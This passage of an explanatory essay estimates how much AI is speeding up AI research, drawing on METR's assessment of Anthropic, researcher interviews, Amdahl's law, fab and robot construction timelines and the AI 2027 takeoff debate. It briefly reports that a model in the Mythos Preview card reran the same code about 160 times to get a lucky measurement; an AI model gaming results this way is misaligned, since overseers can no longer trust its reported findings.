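METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less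 tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. The evidence mostly comes from well-defined tasks, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Outsiders also can't check the 80% estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

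If AI accounts for 80% of a 90% increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula gives that result if AI makes everyone at Anthropic work almost four times faster. This is far above the 1.55 he guessed for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had better models by October. The range is also very wide, since METR would not have been surprised if progress overall were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. With the same 80%, these figures correspond to people working 1.7 and nine times faster.

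Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly responsible for the acceleration. In April 2026, the company found that its capability scores had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times faster than before, depending on where it divided the data. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold, partly because the people behind the main advances said they had made them without much help from AI.

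By August the gap had narrowed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's report described the acceleration due to AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

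In November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Doubling the pace evidently doesn't require AI that can replace the staff, since Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research and development when it released the model in June.

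METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a limit just above the present speed, but not against one somewhat higher. Suppose AI has doubled the speed of the tasks it helps with. The overall speedup is 1.67 times if 20% of research is unaccelerated, and 1.90 times if 5% is. METR's confidence interval includes both figures, although the eventual limit would be five times in the first case and 20 times in the second. The gap between the speedups widens as AI gets faster, and if AI made those tasks ten times faster, they would be 3.6 and 6.9 times.

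### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

A company can double its pace without starting a feedback loop that keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate what such a loop would require. One point on the index is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

They estimate that algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so that 15% more research effort yields about 15% more efficiency. Together, these give the threshold mentioned earlier, a 15% gain in research productivity per point.

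The estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that the gain from AI was roughly zero at the start and uses the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's survey for the end. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken an increase of more than ninefold.

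The 9% is generous in that it counts a gain in people's work as an equal gain in research. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold uplift makes research only 2.15 times as productive, which would put the return at about 5% per point. But the return has been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate its recent value. If the uplift had grown from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, the return over those points would be 19% per point, above the threshold.

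The threshold is uncertain too. Their tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of a tenfold gain per year, which covers every stage of developing a model. With that rate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would exceed it. If research effort has been growing faster than they assumed, the threshold is higher. Effort may have grown faster, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, though that share must have started at 1% or less.

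Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a loop could start and then stall. Suppose half of the compute needed for a model goes to a process that AI can optimize, and the other half to one that it can't. Improving the first process speeds up AI research, which leads to further improvements, but the total compute needed can never fall by more than half. This is Amdahl's law applied to compute instead of time, and they call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

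### Interviews with researchers

Some estimates come from asking AI researchers how large the remaining bottlenecks would be if AI could do all of their work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current and former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times faster, for 900 times as much thinking in total. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional machines.

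| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Speedup of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for three years' worth of progress, 3 times for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for three years' worth, about 3 times for ten years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for three years' worth, 5 to 10 times for ten years' worth |

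All of these estimates are far below 900, and most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. If we assume that AI speeds up only the thinking, the first researcher's estimate for a single project implies an unaccelerated share of about two-thirds. The fourth researcher's estimate implies a share of 7% if the copies could not divide the work at all, and 10% if they could divide it perfectly.

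The researchers disagreed most about whether they could shorten the experiments. Some thought AI could save a lot of time by running experiments at a smaller scale whenever possible. The third researcher estimated that this would make the experimental part of a project ten times faster, while the first expected a gain of only 5%. One interviewee said a small test might not have shown the value of training language models on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2.

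Their answers also don't fit a model in which a fixed share of the work is unaccelerated, because that would produce the same speedup over any period. The first and fifth researchers expected larger speedups over longer periods, and the fourth expected smaller ones. Forethought found its interviewees through professional contacts and thought they best represented researchers who expect rapid progress. With five people and such different answers, the interviews are more useful for showing why the researchers disagree than for estimating the speedup.

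A larger study lists similar constraints but gives no estimates of the speedup. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad ones rather than in producing them.

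One researcher at a leading company said human time was a major constraint but would stop being one once models could judge their own answers well enough. People at such companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The difference may reflect what company researchers have seen at work, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. The number of people who mention a constraint doesn't show how much time it takes, so the study can't be used to estimate the share of research that AI doesn't speed up.

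### The share that each figure would imply

Applying the backward formula to the main estimates gives a wide range of unaccelerated shares.

| Estimate | Speedup | Share if AI does the rest instantly | Share if AI does the rest ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | 12.5% | 3% |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 times | 25% | 17% |
| METR's estimate, counting only the part due to AI | 1.7 times | 59% | 54% |
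| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 times | 65% | 61% |

Much of this variation comes from measuring different things. The first row is about writing code, the second and fourth are about people's work, and the third is about how quickly models improve. Anthropic's staff could be four times as productive while its models improve 1.7 times as fast, so these two estimates are compatible. But their implied shares, 25% and 59%, can't both describe the same bottleneck.

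The formula also gives the wrong answer when people change what they do. In the previous section's example, researchers spent 30% of their time on coding, and AI made coding 30 times faster. They wrote much more code, and their research output rose to 2.8 times its earlier level. The formula gives an unaccelerated share of about a third for a 2.8-fold speedup, but the true share was 70%.

A shortage of compute can cause the opposite error. Suppose AI made every task that researchers do four times faster. If experiment compute stayed the same, Greenblatt's formula would give a speedup of 2.15 times. Someone who applied Amdahl's law to that figure would wrongly conclude that up to 47% of the work was in tasks that AI couldn't speed up.

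Finally, the unaccelerated share changes as AI takes on more tasks. Anthropic's AI systems completed far more of its development work in August 2026 than in March, so this share had probably fallen, and a speedup limit calculated from the spring figure would have been too low.

### What companies could measure

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how quickly the companies' algorithms are becoming more efficient, how the companies divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

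OpenAI has started to publish measures of this kind. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers its use of agents relative to the cost of human labor, how its researchers spend their time, how much code they change, how many experiments they run, and its own version of the capabilities index. The data on researchers' time are especially relevant to the unaccelerated share. Counts of experiments can mislead in the same way as counts of code. For example, at the end of one task in the Mythos Preview card, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same code to try to get a lucky measurement.

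The best evidence would come from randomly giving teams more labor or more compute, a variation on the experiments Benjamin Jones suggests. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labor instead of human labor to lower the cost. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

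Managers' answers could help distinguish a shortage of compute from other bottlenecks. If Greenblatt's exponents held for doublings like these, managers should expect 46% more progress from doubling the researchers' labor alone and 37% more from doubling the compute alone. If they said doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would double progress, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and compute would be close to zero, and faster AI researchers would mostly wait for experiments.

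## Building factories, chips and power plants

A company that is short of compute for experiments can buy more chips, but making them takes factories, specialized machines and electricity. AI systems could help plan the construction, and robots might eventually do much of the physical work. How much time they could save depends on which steps have to wait for others, a problem that project planners studied closely in the 1950s.

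### Paying to finish sooner

The critical path method grew out of a scheduling project that the chemical company DuPont began in December 1956 and carried out with the computer maker Remington Rand, as Kelley, Walker and Sayer recall in *The origins of CPM* (1989). In the method, which Kelley and Walker explained in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959), a planner lists every job in a project, estimates how long each will take, and notes which other jobs must finish first. Each job can start as soon as the last of those is done, so working through the list in order gives the earliest possible finishing date. The jobs with no room for delay form the critical path, and the others have some slack, which planners call float.

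Waiting for a delivery or for approval of funds also counts as a job. Physical limits also constrain the plan. Ten people may be available for a job that has room for only five, or one job may make it unsafe to do another at the same time.

Each job has a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, the shortest time possible at any price. A manager can shorten a job from its normal duration toward its crash duration by paying for more workers, longer hours or different equipment. Planners call this crashing the job. Kelley and Walker assumed that each further day saved on a job costs at least as much as the one before.

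Suppose a company is building a factory. Preparing the site takes two months, and putting up the building then takes eight. The company orders the machines on the first day, and they arrive seven months later. Installing and testing them takes three months and can't start until the building is finished and the machines have arrived. The chain through the building takes 13 months and the chain through the machines takes ten, so the building is critical and the machines have three months of float.

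The company can shorten construction of the building to four months at $2 million per month saved, delivery to five months at $5 million, and installation to two months at $8 million. It can't prepare the site any faster.

| Finishing time | Cheapest way to save the last month | Cost of that month |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months | No crashing | – |
| 12, 11 and 10 months | Shorten construction | $2 million each |
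| 9 months | Shorten construction and delivery | $7 million |
| 8 months | Shorten installation | $8 million |

After the first three months of savings, both chains take ten months, and shortening only one of them would not finish the project sooner. The shortest possible schedule is eight months, at a total cost of $21 million. A company that crashed every job as far as possible would spend $26 million and finish no sooner. In *Linear programming*, Swanson (1973) offered a systematic way to choose which jobs to crash, which he thought many project managers lacked.

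Rushing research and development also makes it more expensive. The economist F. M. Scherer gave three reasons in the 1960s: teams make mistakes when they start a step before learning the results of the last one, they pay for several approaches at once in case some fail, and each extra engineer on a task adds less than the one before. Edwin Mansfield later found a similar trade-off between time and cost in industrial innovations. In 1989 Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool introduced the term "time compression diseconomies" for cases in which a company builds up less know-how by doubling its research spending for half as long. The duplication parameter, λ, describes the same kind of loss. If λ is 0.7, twice the effort for half the time produces about 19% less progress.

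### Liberty ships

American shipyards built Liberty ships, simple cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. *Liberty Ship SS Robert E. Peary built in 4 days* gives a total of 2,710 ships from 18 yards, while the French Ministry of Culture's *Liberty ship* gives 2,751, with an average building time of 70 days. Workers launched the first one in September 1941 after 150 days, during which they also built the shipyard. According to Maritime Reporter (2014), the average had fallen to 42 days by the middle of the war, and by 1943 the yards were completing three ships a day.

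At that rate, about 126 ships must have been under construction at once, or seven per yard. Each yard would have finished a ship every six days. Using 18 yards instead of one raised throughput 18-fold but did not shorten the time needed to build each ship. Reducing that time also raised throughput, because each place in a yard became free sooner for the next ship. If ships had still taken 150 days, the same 126 places would have produced fewer than one a day.

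The bottleneck was usually the slip, the sloping berth where workers assembled a ship before launching it. Naval Gazing (2021) reports that the average time on the slip fell by 80% between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth. If the improvement was steady, each doubling of the number of rounds cut the time by about 38%. The best yard, Oregon Shipbuilding, kept up a pace of 17 days per round in mid-1943.

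In November 1942, a yard in Richmond, California launched the *Robert E. Peary* 4 days, 15 hours and 29 minutes after laying the keel, and finished it three days later. The yard had already built sections weighing 250 tons, some with engines installed, according to ShipIndex's *SS Robert E. Peary*. An average Liberty ship took 592,000 hours of labor, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*. Doing that work between keel laying and launch would have required about 5,300 people on the hull day and night, far more than could have fitted.

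Prefabrication moved most of this work off the slip. Many teams could build sections at the same time in other parts of the yard, and the ship occupied the slip only while workers joined the sections. But the record doesn't include the time spent making the sections. A customer who ordered a ship when no sections were ready would have waited much longer than a week. The *Peary* was also a publicity stunt that used an enormous amount of labor and equipment, and no yard kept up that pace.

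### Chip factories

A modern chip factory, or fab, is much harder to build than a cargo ship. According to Semiconductor Digest, the engineering company Exyte, which has worked on almost 300 fabs, estimates that construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. A large fab can contain 2,000 machines with about 50 connections each.

Exyte's early 2025 figures for how long it takes to build a fab cover the time from permitting and design to the first wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. The Taiwanese figure is for one very large fab. TrendForce gives averages, measured from the start of construction, from a study of 635 fabs by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

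| Place | Exyte, including permits and design | CSET average from groundbreaking to production, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | – | 19 months |
| South Korea | – | 20 months |
| Taiwan | About 20 months | 22 months |
| United States | 38 months | 24 months |
| Southeast Asia | – | 26 months |
| Europe | 34 months | – |

American fabs took on average less than three months longer than Taiwanese ones, measured from groundbreaking. Much of the 18-month gap in Exyte's figures may therefore come before construction starts, although the comparison is rough because recent fabs are larger and more complicated. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to slow permits and to builders not working around the clock. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* also found that regulation slows construction in the United States.

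Experience also speeds up construction. An Exyte executive explained that Taiwanese builders can work from drawings with half the usual detail because they do this kind of work every day. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* points to a shortage of experienced builders in the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, took almost five years to build its first fab in Arizona. Now that it has found reliable contractors and learned where the problems were, it hopes to build later fabs there in about two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*.

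TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to full capacity. Developing a new chip technology as well brings the total to five to seven years, he said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会* that by October TSMC had almost 25 building projects under way at once. These projects add capacity but do not make any one fab ready sooner.

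The ramp-up is slow partly because wafers go through a long series of steps. In mid-2026 TSMC held about 87 days' worth of inventory. This is only a rough guide to how long a wafer spends in the fab, because the figure also includes raw materials and finished chips. If a wafer does take about that long, engineers who wait for finished wafers before each adjustment can make only about four successive adjustments a year. They can learn faster by testing many variations at once and measuring wafers partway through.

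### Machines and electricity

The most advanced fabs depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and delivery takes more than a year, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML (2026) planned to raise its capacity for the main type by 30%, from around 65 machines in 2026 to about 85 in 2027. If capacity kept growing by 30% a year, it would double every 2.6 years.

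ASML still expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, as Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports. Some customers have already asked about orders for 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026).

Data centers also need transformers, which convert electricity to the right voltage. If a data center's transformers take three years to arrive, it can't open any sooner, even if the building and chips are ready in two.

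A company in this position can pay to move up the queue, but that delays another company's order. The industry as a whole can build faster only if suppliers make more machines. To do that, the suppliers may need new factories and components of their own, so the critical path can run through several companies.

### Which delays labor could shorten

The main causes of these delays are physical processes that take time, queues for scarce supplies, the need for permission, and the pace companies choose. Many delays have more than one cause.

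| Delay | Main causes | What more AI labor or robots could do |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a wafer | Physical process | Little, unless engineers redesign the steps |
| Building a fab | Physical process and a shortage of skilled builders | Work day and night, and replace scarce builders |
| Ramping up a fab | Physical process | Find faults sooner and choose better tests |
| American permits | Permission | Prepare applications faster, but not make the decision |
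| EUV machines | Queue and physical process | Help ASML and its suppliers expand |
| Opening date of TSMC's second Arizona fab | Partly chosen pace | Little, if the company is not in a hurry |

TSMC had planned to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan. By October it was aiming for the third quarter. ASML also saved time after demand rose, by shortening its tests and using clean rooms for production instead of research. So today's durations are longer than the physical minimum and reflect what companies have found worthwhile at current prices. An AI boom that made each month more valuable would lead them to pay to shorten more jobs.

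Robots could help most where skilled labor is scarce or workers go home at night. If a third of a fab's construction time is spent waiting for the next shift, continuous work could cut three years to two. But robots also need room to work, and they can't install a machine before the building exists. Exyte recommends testing a digital copy of the fab during the design phase, which is one way to take work off the critical path. This finds problems before they are built into the real fab, and AI systems could do much of the testing.

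### Amodei and the speed of the outside world

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei imagined millions of AI systems more capable than leading scientists and asked what would limit them. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five constraints: experiments take time, some questions need data nobody has yet, some systems are inherently complex, people may resist change or have to stay involved, and physical laws set absolute limits.

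Amodei still expected AI to speed up biology enormously. He noticed that a small number of researchers make many of the most important discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Slow experiments didn't cause most of that delay. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, a problem Amodei called serial dependence, but he thought that many, perhaps most, were independent enough to pursue in parallel.

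Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. A tenfold speedup is possible only if the parts that AI can't shorten would have taken up no more than a tenth of the original time. CRISPR shows that some delays had nothing to do with experiments, but a few missed opportunities can't establish a figure that low for all of biology. Amodei applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He expected such improvement to happen but to have less effect than many people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would come to limit what smarter systems could achieve.

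A reader in a discussion of the essay *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought it underestimated how much AI could speed up experiments. The reader argued that human-like robots could carry them out at least ten times faster than people, and that AI might also reach nanotechnology fairly quickly, which would remove much of the remaining delay. The speedup from robots depends on how much of an experiment's time is spent handling things. If cells need 20 days to grow in a 30-day experiment, robots that did everything else instantly would make it only 1.5 times faster. Nanotechnology would avoid this limit only if researchers could develop it without many slow experiments in a row.

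### How fast robot production could grow

The growth of robot production so far gives a starting point for ordinary manufacturing. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They weren't confident this rate would continue, because the numbers were small and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots, at about 81,000 a year, was doubling every ten months, and production of robotic arms, a much older product, was doubling about every eight years.

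A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Tesla's factory in Shanghai produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Western companies could save time by converting existing car factories, which takes six to ten months. Building more sites at once would increase later production but wouldn't produce the first new robots any sooner.

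Wars show how production responds to sudden, urgent demand. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and in tank production from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold. Synthetic rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year, doubling about every five and a half months. Even so, building that industry from almost nothing took four years.

Parts could also run short. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into a slower, stronger one. If every manufacturer of the scarcest types supplied only humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimated that if robots became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years later, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume human-run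 factories and mostly exclude robots that build more robots.

### Robots that build robots

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss what they call an industrial explosion, in which automated industry expands itself faster and faster. They describe three phases: first AI directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without human labor, and finally machines manufacture things with atomic precision. They also discuss an argument that physical output could eventually double every week. The human economy now doubles about every 15 years, according to Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*.

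Davidson and MacAskill think the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is Trammell's point that factories, unlike research teams, don't lose output when they duplicate each other's work.

Labor would quickly stop being a constraint. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest, each needing about 2,000 people to build it and 2,000 to 6,000 to run it. If one robot could replace one person, a factory of this size could produce enough robots to build and run a second one in less than a week. The second factory would still need a building, machinery and parts, and the speed of expansion would depend on how quickly those could be supplied.

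Capacity could double quickly even if factories take a long time to build, because each factory might equip many others. Suppose each round of construction takes eight months and multiplies total capacity by the same factor.

| Growth in capacity per eight-month round | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months |
| 4 times | 4 months |
| 16 times | 2 months |
| 256 times | 1 month |
| About 34 billion times | 1 week |

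On this arithmetic, doubling every few months looks possible if suppliers of parts and machinery can grow as quickly as the robot factories. Doubling every week looks possible only if each round is much shorter than eight months. Prefabricated factories could shorten the last stage of construction, as prefabricated sections did for the *Peary*. But an industry that is reproducing itself also has to make the additional prefabricated parts and the machines that make them. The time for a whole round includes that work, except where existing stocks can cover it.

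Forethought's forecast assumes that experience will shorten the rounds. It uses Wright's law, the observation that each doubling of the total number of units ever made tends to lower the cost by a similar percentage. The falling time needed to build each Liberty ship is a related pattern. More intelligent systems might learn more from each unit. If industry run by human-level intelligence would reach monthly doublings with 100 billion robots, a superintelligence that learned ten times as much from each robot could reach them with 10 billion. This would be a one-time gain, after which doubling times would fall with experience at the same rate as before.

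The slowest essential input can hold back everything else. If each new robot needed chips that only EUV machines can make, and ASML's capacity kept doubling every 2.6 years, robot production could not double every few months for long. Manufacturers might avoid this limit by using older chips or running several robots from one chip. Robots might also help ASML's suppliers expand, but fabs and lithography machines have longer lead times than robot factories.

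Natural resources also limit growth. An industry that started with a million robots and doubled every week would have a trillion after 20 weeks and a quadrillion after 30. Even if such a rate were possible, it could last only a few months before the robots ran short of materials, energy or space.

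## How takeoff forecasts treat the limit

Factories, fabs and power plants take so long to build that the forecasts with the fastest takeoffs rely on better software instead. One of the best known is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in 2025 with a research supplement by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

### AI 2027's multipliers

The forecast splits the path to superintelligence into milestones. For each one, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would take to reach it from the previous one without help from AI. They then divided that time by a progress multiplier, which rises as AI improves.

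| Milestone | What the AI can do | Human-only time from the previous milestone | Multiplier once reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply | 2.5 to 6.3 years | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | 3.4 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | 19 years | 250 |
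| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 95 years | 2,000 |

The first step starts from an AI that matches the best human coders on a benchmark of AI research tasks, and its estimate includes recent growth in compute. The other three steps assume that compute stays fixed, and they add up to about 117 years. If each kept the multiplier of its starting milestone, the three would take 3.4/5 + 19/25 + 95/250 years, or 1.8 years. The multipliers rise during each step, which would shorten this further.

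Steve Newman, who expected slower progress, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that speedups this large are possible only if AI speeds up almost every detail of the research. Suppose the research consists of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little or no help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster, which rules out multipliers of 250 and 2,000.

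A limit of 100 would delay superintelligence less than one might expect. If u is the unaccelerated share and the multipliers apply to everything else, the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is

years = 117.4u + 1.82(1 − u)

| Unaccelerated share | Greatest possible speedup | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.8 years |
| 1% | 100 times | 3.0 years |
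| 5% | 20 times | 7.6 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 13.4 years |
| 20% | 5 times | 24.9 years |

Each percentage point adds about 14 months. Newman's ten activities would therefore rule out the two highest multipliers but delay superintelligence by little more than a year. The forecast depends much more on whether the limit is closer to 10 or 100.

One reader suggested that Amdahl's law could shorten the forecast, because some part of research may be especially slow for people. Suppose 199 activities take people a year each, one takes 100 years, and all 200 can be done at the same time. An AI that is half as fast as people at the easy activities but 100 times faster at the hard one would finish in two years instead of 100. The arithmetic is right, but Newman replied that no single serial task holds up human research in this way, and the reader had not named one.

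### The argument with Greenblatt

AI 2027's forecasters had anticipated the objection. In their supplement, they imagine an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Even if carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, much better choices could more than double the pace of progress. Newman accepted that good choices can make up for some slow work but doubted they could make up for all of it. He also expected AI to be able to program experiments long before it could choose them well.

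One of the forecasters disagreed that AI would master long coding projects before it mastered the choice of experiments. Developers can easily train AI on short coding tasks because a computer can check the results. A coding project that takes a person months may have few intermediate results that anyone can check, so it may be about as hard to train for as work that calls for judgment. If so, AI would master both skills at around the same time.

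Ryan Greenblatt's main reply was that a superhuman AI researcher, as the milestone is defined, can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including whichever part would otherwise hold everything up. That leaves no activities on which AI is worse than people. He expected such a system to match the best human experts at nearly everything except vision and physical tasks.

He also pointed out that the forecast assumes 30 times as many AI researchers as human ones, each working 30 times faster. Even if AI were no better than people at Newman's ten activities, and extra copies didn't help, it would do them 30 times faster. The time they take would fall from 1% of the original total to a thirtieth of 1%, which raises the limit on the speedup from 100 to 3,000.

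This reply holds for thinking but not for experiments, which take as long as before however fast the researchers think. Greenblatt illustrated the difference with pure mathematics. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times normal speed, he would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster. Newman's argument, as worded, would apply to mathematics as much as to AI research. Greenblatt concluded that any real obstacle to a very large speedup in AI research must come from compute.

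Greenblatt thought AI could partly overcome that obstacle by using compute better. By his estimate, the median employee of an AI company gets about a tenth as much from the same compute as the best one. An AI two such tenfold steps above the best employee would get 100 times as much as that employee. This extrapolates far beyond human ability, and Greenblatt himself called it naive, though he saw no sign of the gains slowing within the human range. If the extrapolation is wrong, the multiplier of 250 is hard to defend, because for the 100-day project to go 250 times faster, its 20 days of experiments would have to fit into less than ten hours.

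Another reader compared Newman to someone who thinks airplanes must take millions of years to develop because evolution works that slowly. Engineers built airplanes without considering methods that take a million years, and a fast-thinking AI might likewise skip methods that require months of experiments and instead learn what it can from very small models. Newman replied that better algorithms are only part of what goes into a new model, and that discoveries made on small models might improve only some of its abilities.

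Newman conceded that his use of Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He still thought that making better models involves many activities far from what people usually call AI research, such as collecting specialized data and judging the quality of creative writing. He argued that if a superhuman AI researcher has to be able to do all of that, the forecast allows too little time to get there from the superhuman coder, and if it doesn't, the multipliers are too high.

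Greenblatt's definition therefore moves the difficulty earlier in the forecast. If AI can't do the last few activities, it isn't yet a superhuman AI researcher, and the milestone arrives later. The delay may still be modest. If the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher needed 15 years of human work instead of 3.4, the total would rise by 2.3 years, provided the superhuman coder made research five times faster. Greenblatt thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. He expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the forecast, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

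Newman also proposed a way to check who was right. AI could already speed up some tasks enormously, so he suggested tracking how many tasks it speeds up at least a little, and whether it needs less human supervision. If the gains were strong but stayed limited to a narrow set of tasks, that would suggest the forecast was too optimistic. The share of Anthropic's research that AI does with little supervision rose rapidly during 2026, which is some evidence for the forecast, although it doesn't show which tasks remain.

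### How growth models count extra researchers

Economic models of an intelligence explosion usually start from full automation. They represent the limit with an exponent that reduces the value of each additional researcher, rather than with a list of slow activities.

The toy model in which AI researchers write papers comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They summarize the strength of the feedback loop with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A doubling of software is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. If r is above 1, each software doubling takes less time than the last.

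If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress becomes much slower. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures leave out duplicated work, which would make the feedback loop less responsive.

Davidson and Tom Houlden included duplication in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). With their median values, the growth rate of software S depends on research labor L and experiment compute C as follows:

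growth rate of S ∝ (L^0.5 × C^0.5)^0.6 × S^(−0.25)

The exponent of 0.6 is the duplication parameter λ. Labor contributes only half of the research input, so doubling labor raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 1.23. If p stands for this combined exponent of 0.3, the length of each doubling is

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Only r determines whether progress accelerates. The smaller p is, the more gradually it speeds up or slows down.

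| Returns to research (r) | Change in doubling time without duplication or compute limits (p = 1) | Change with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9% longer |
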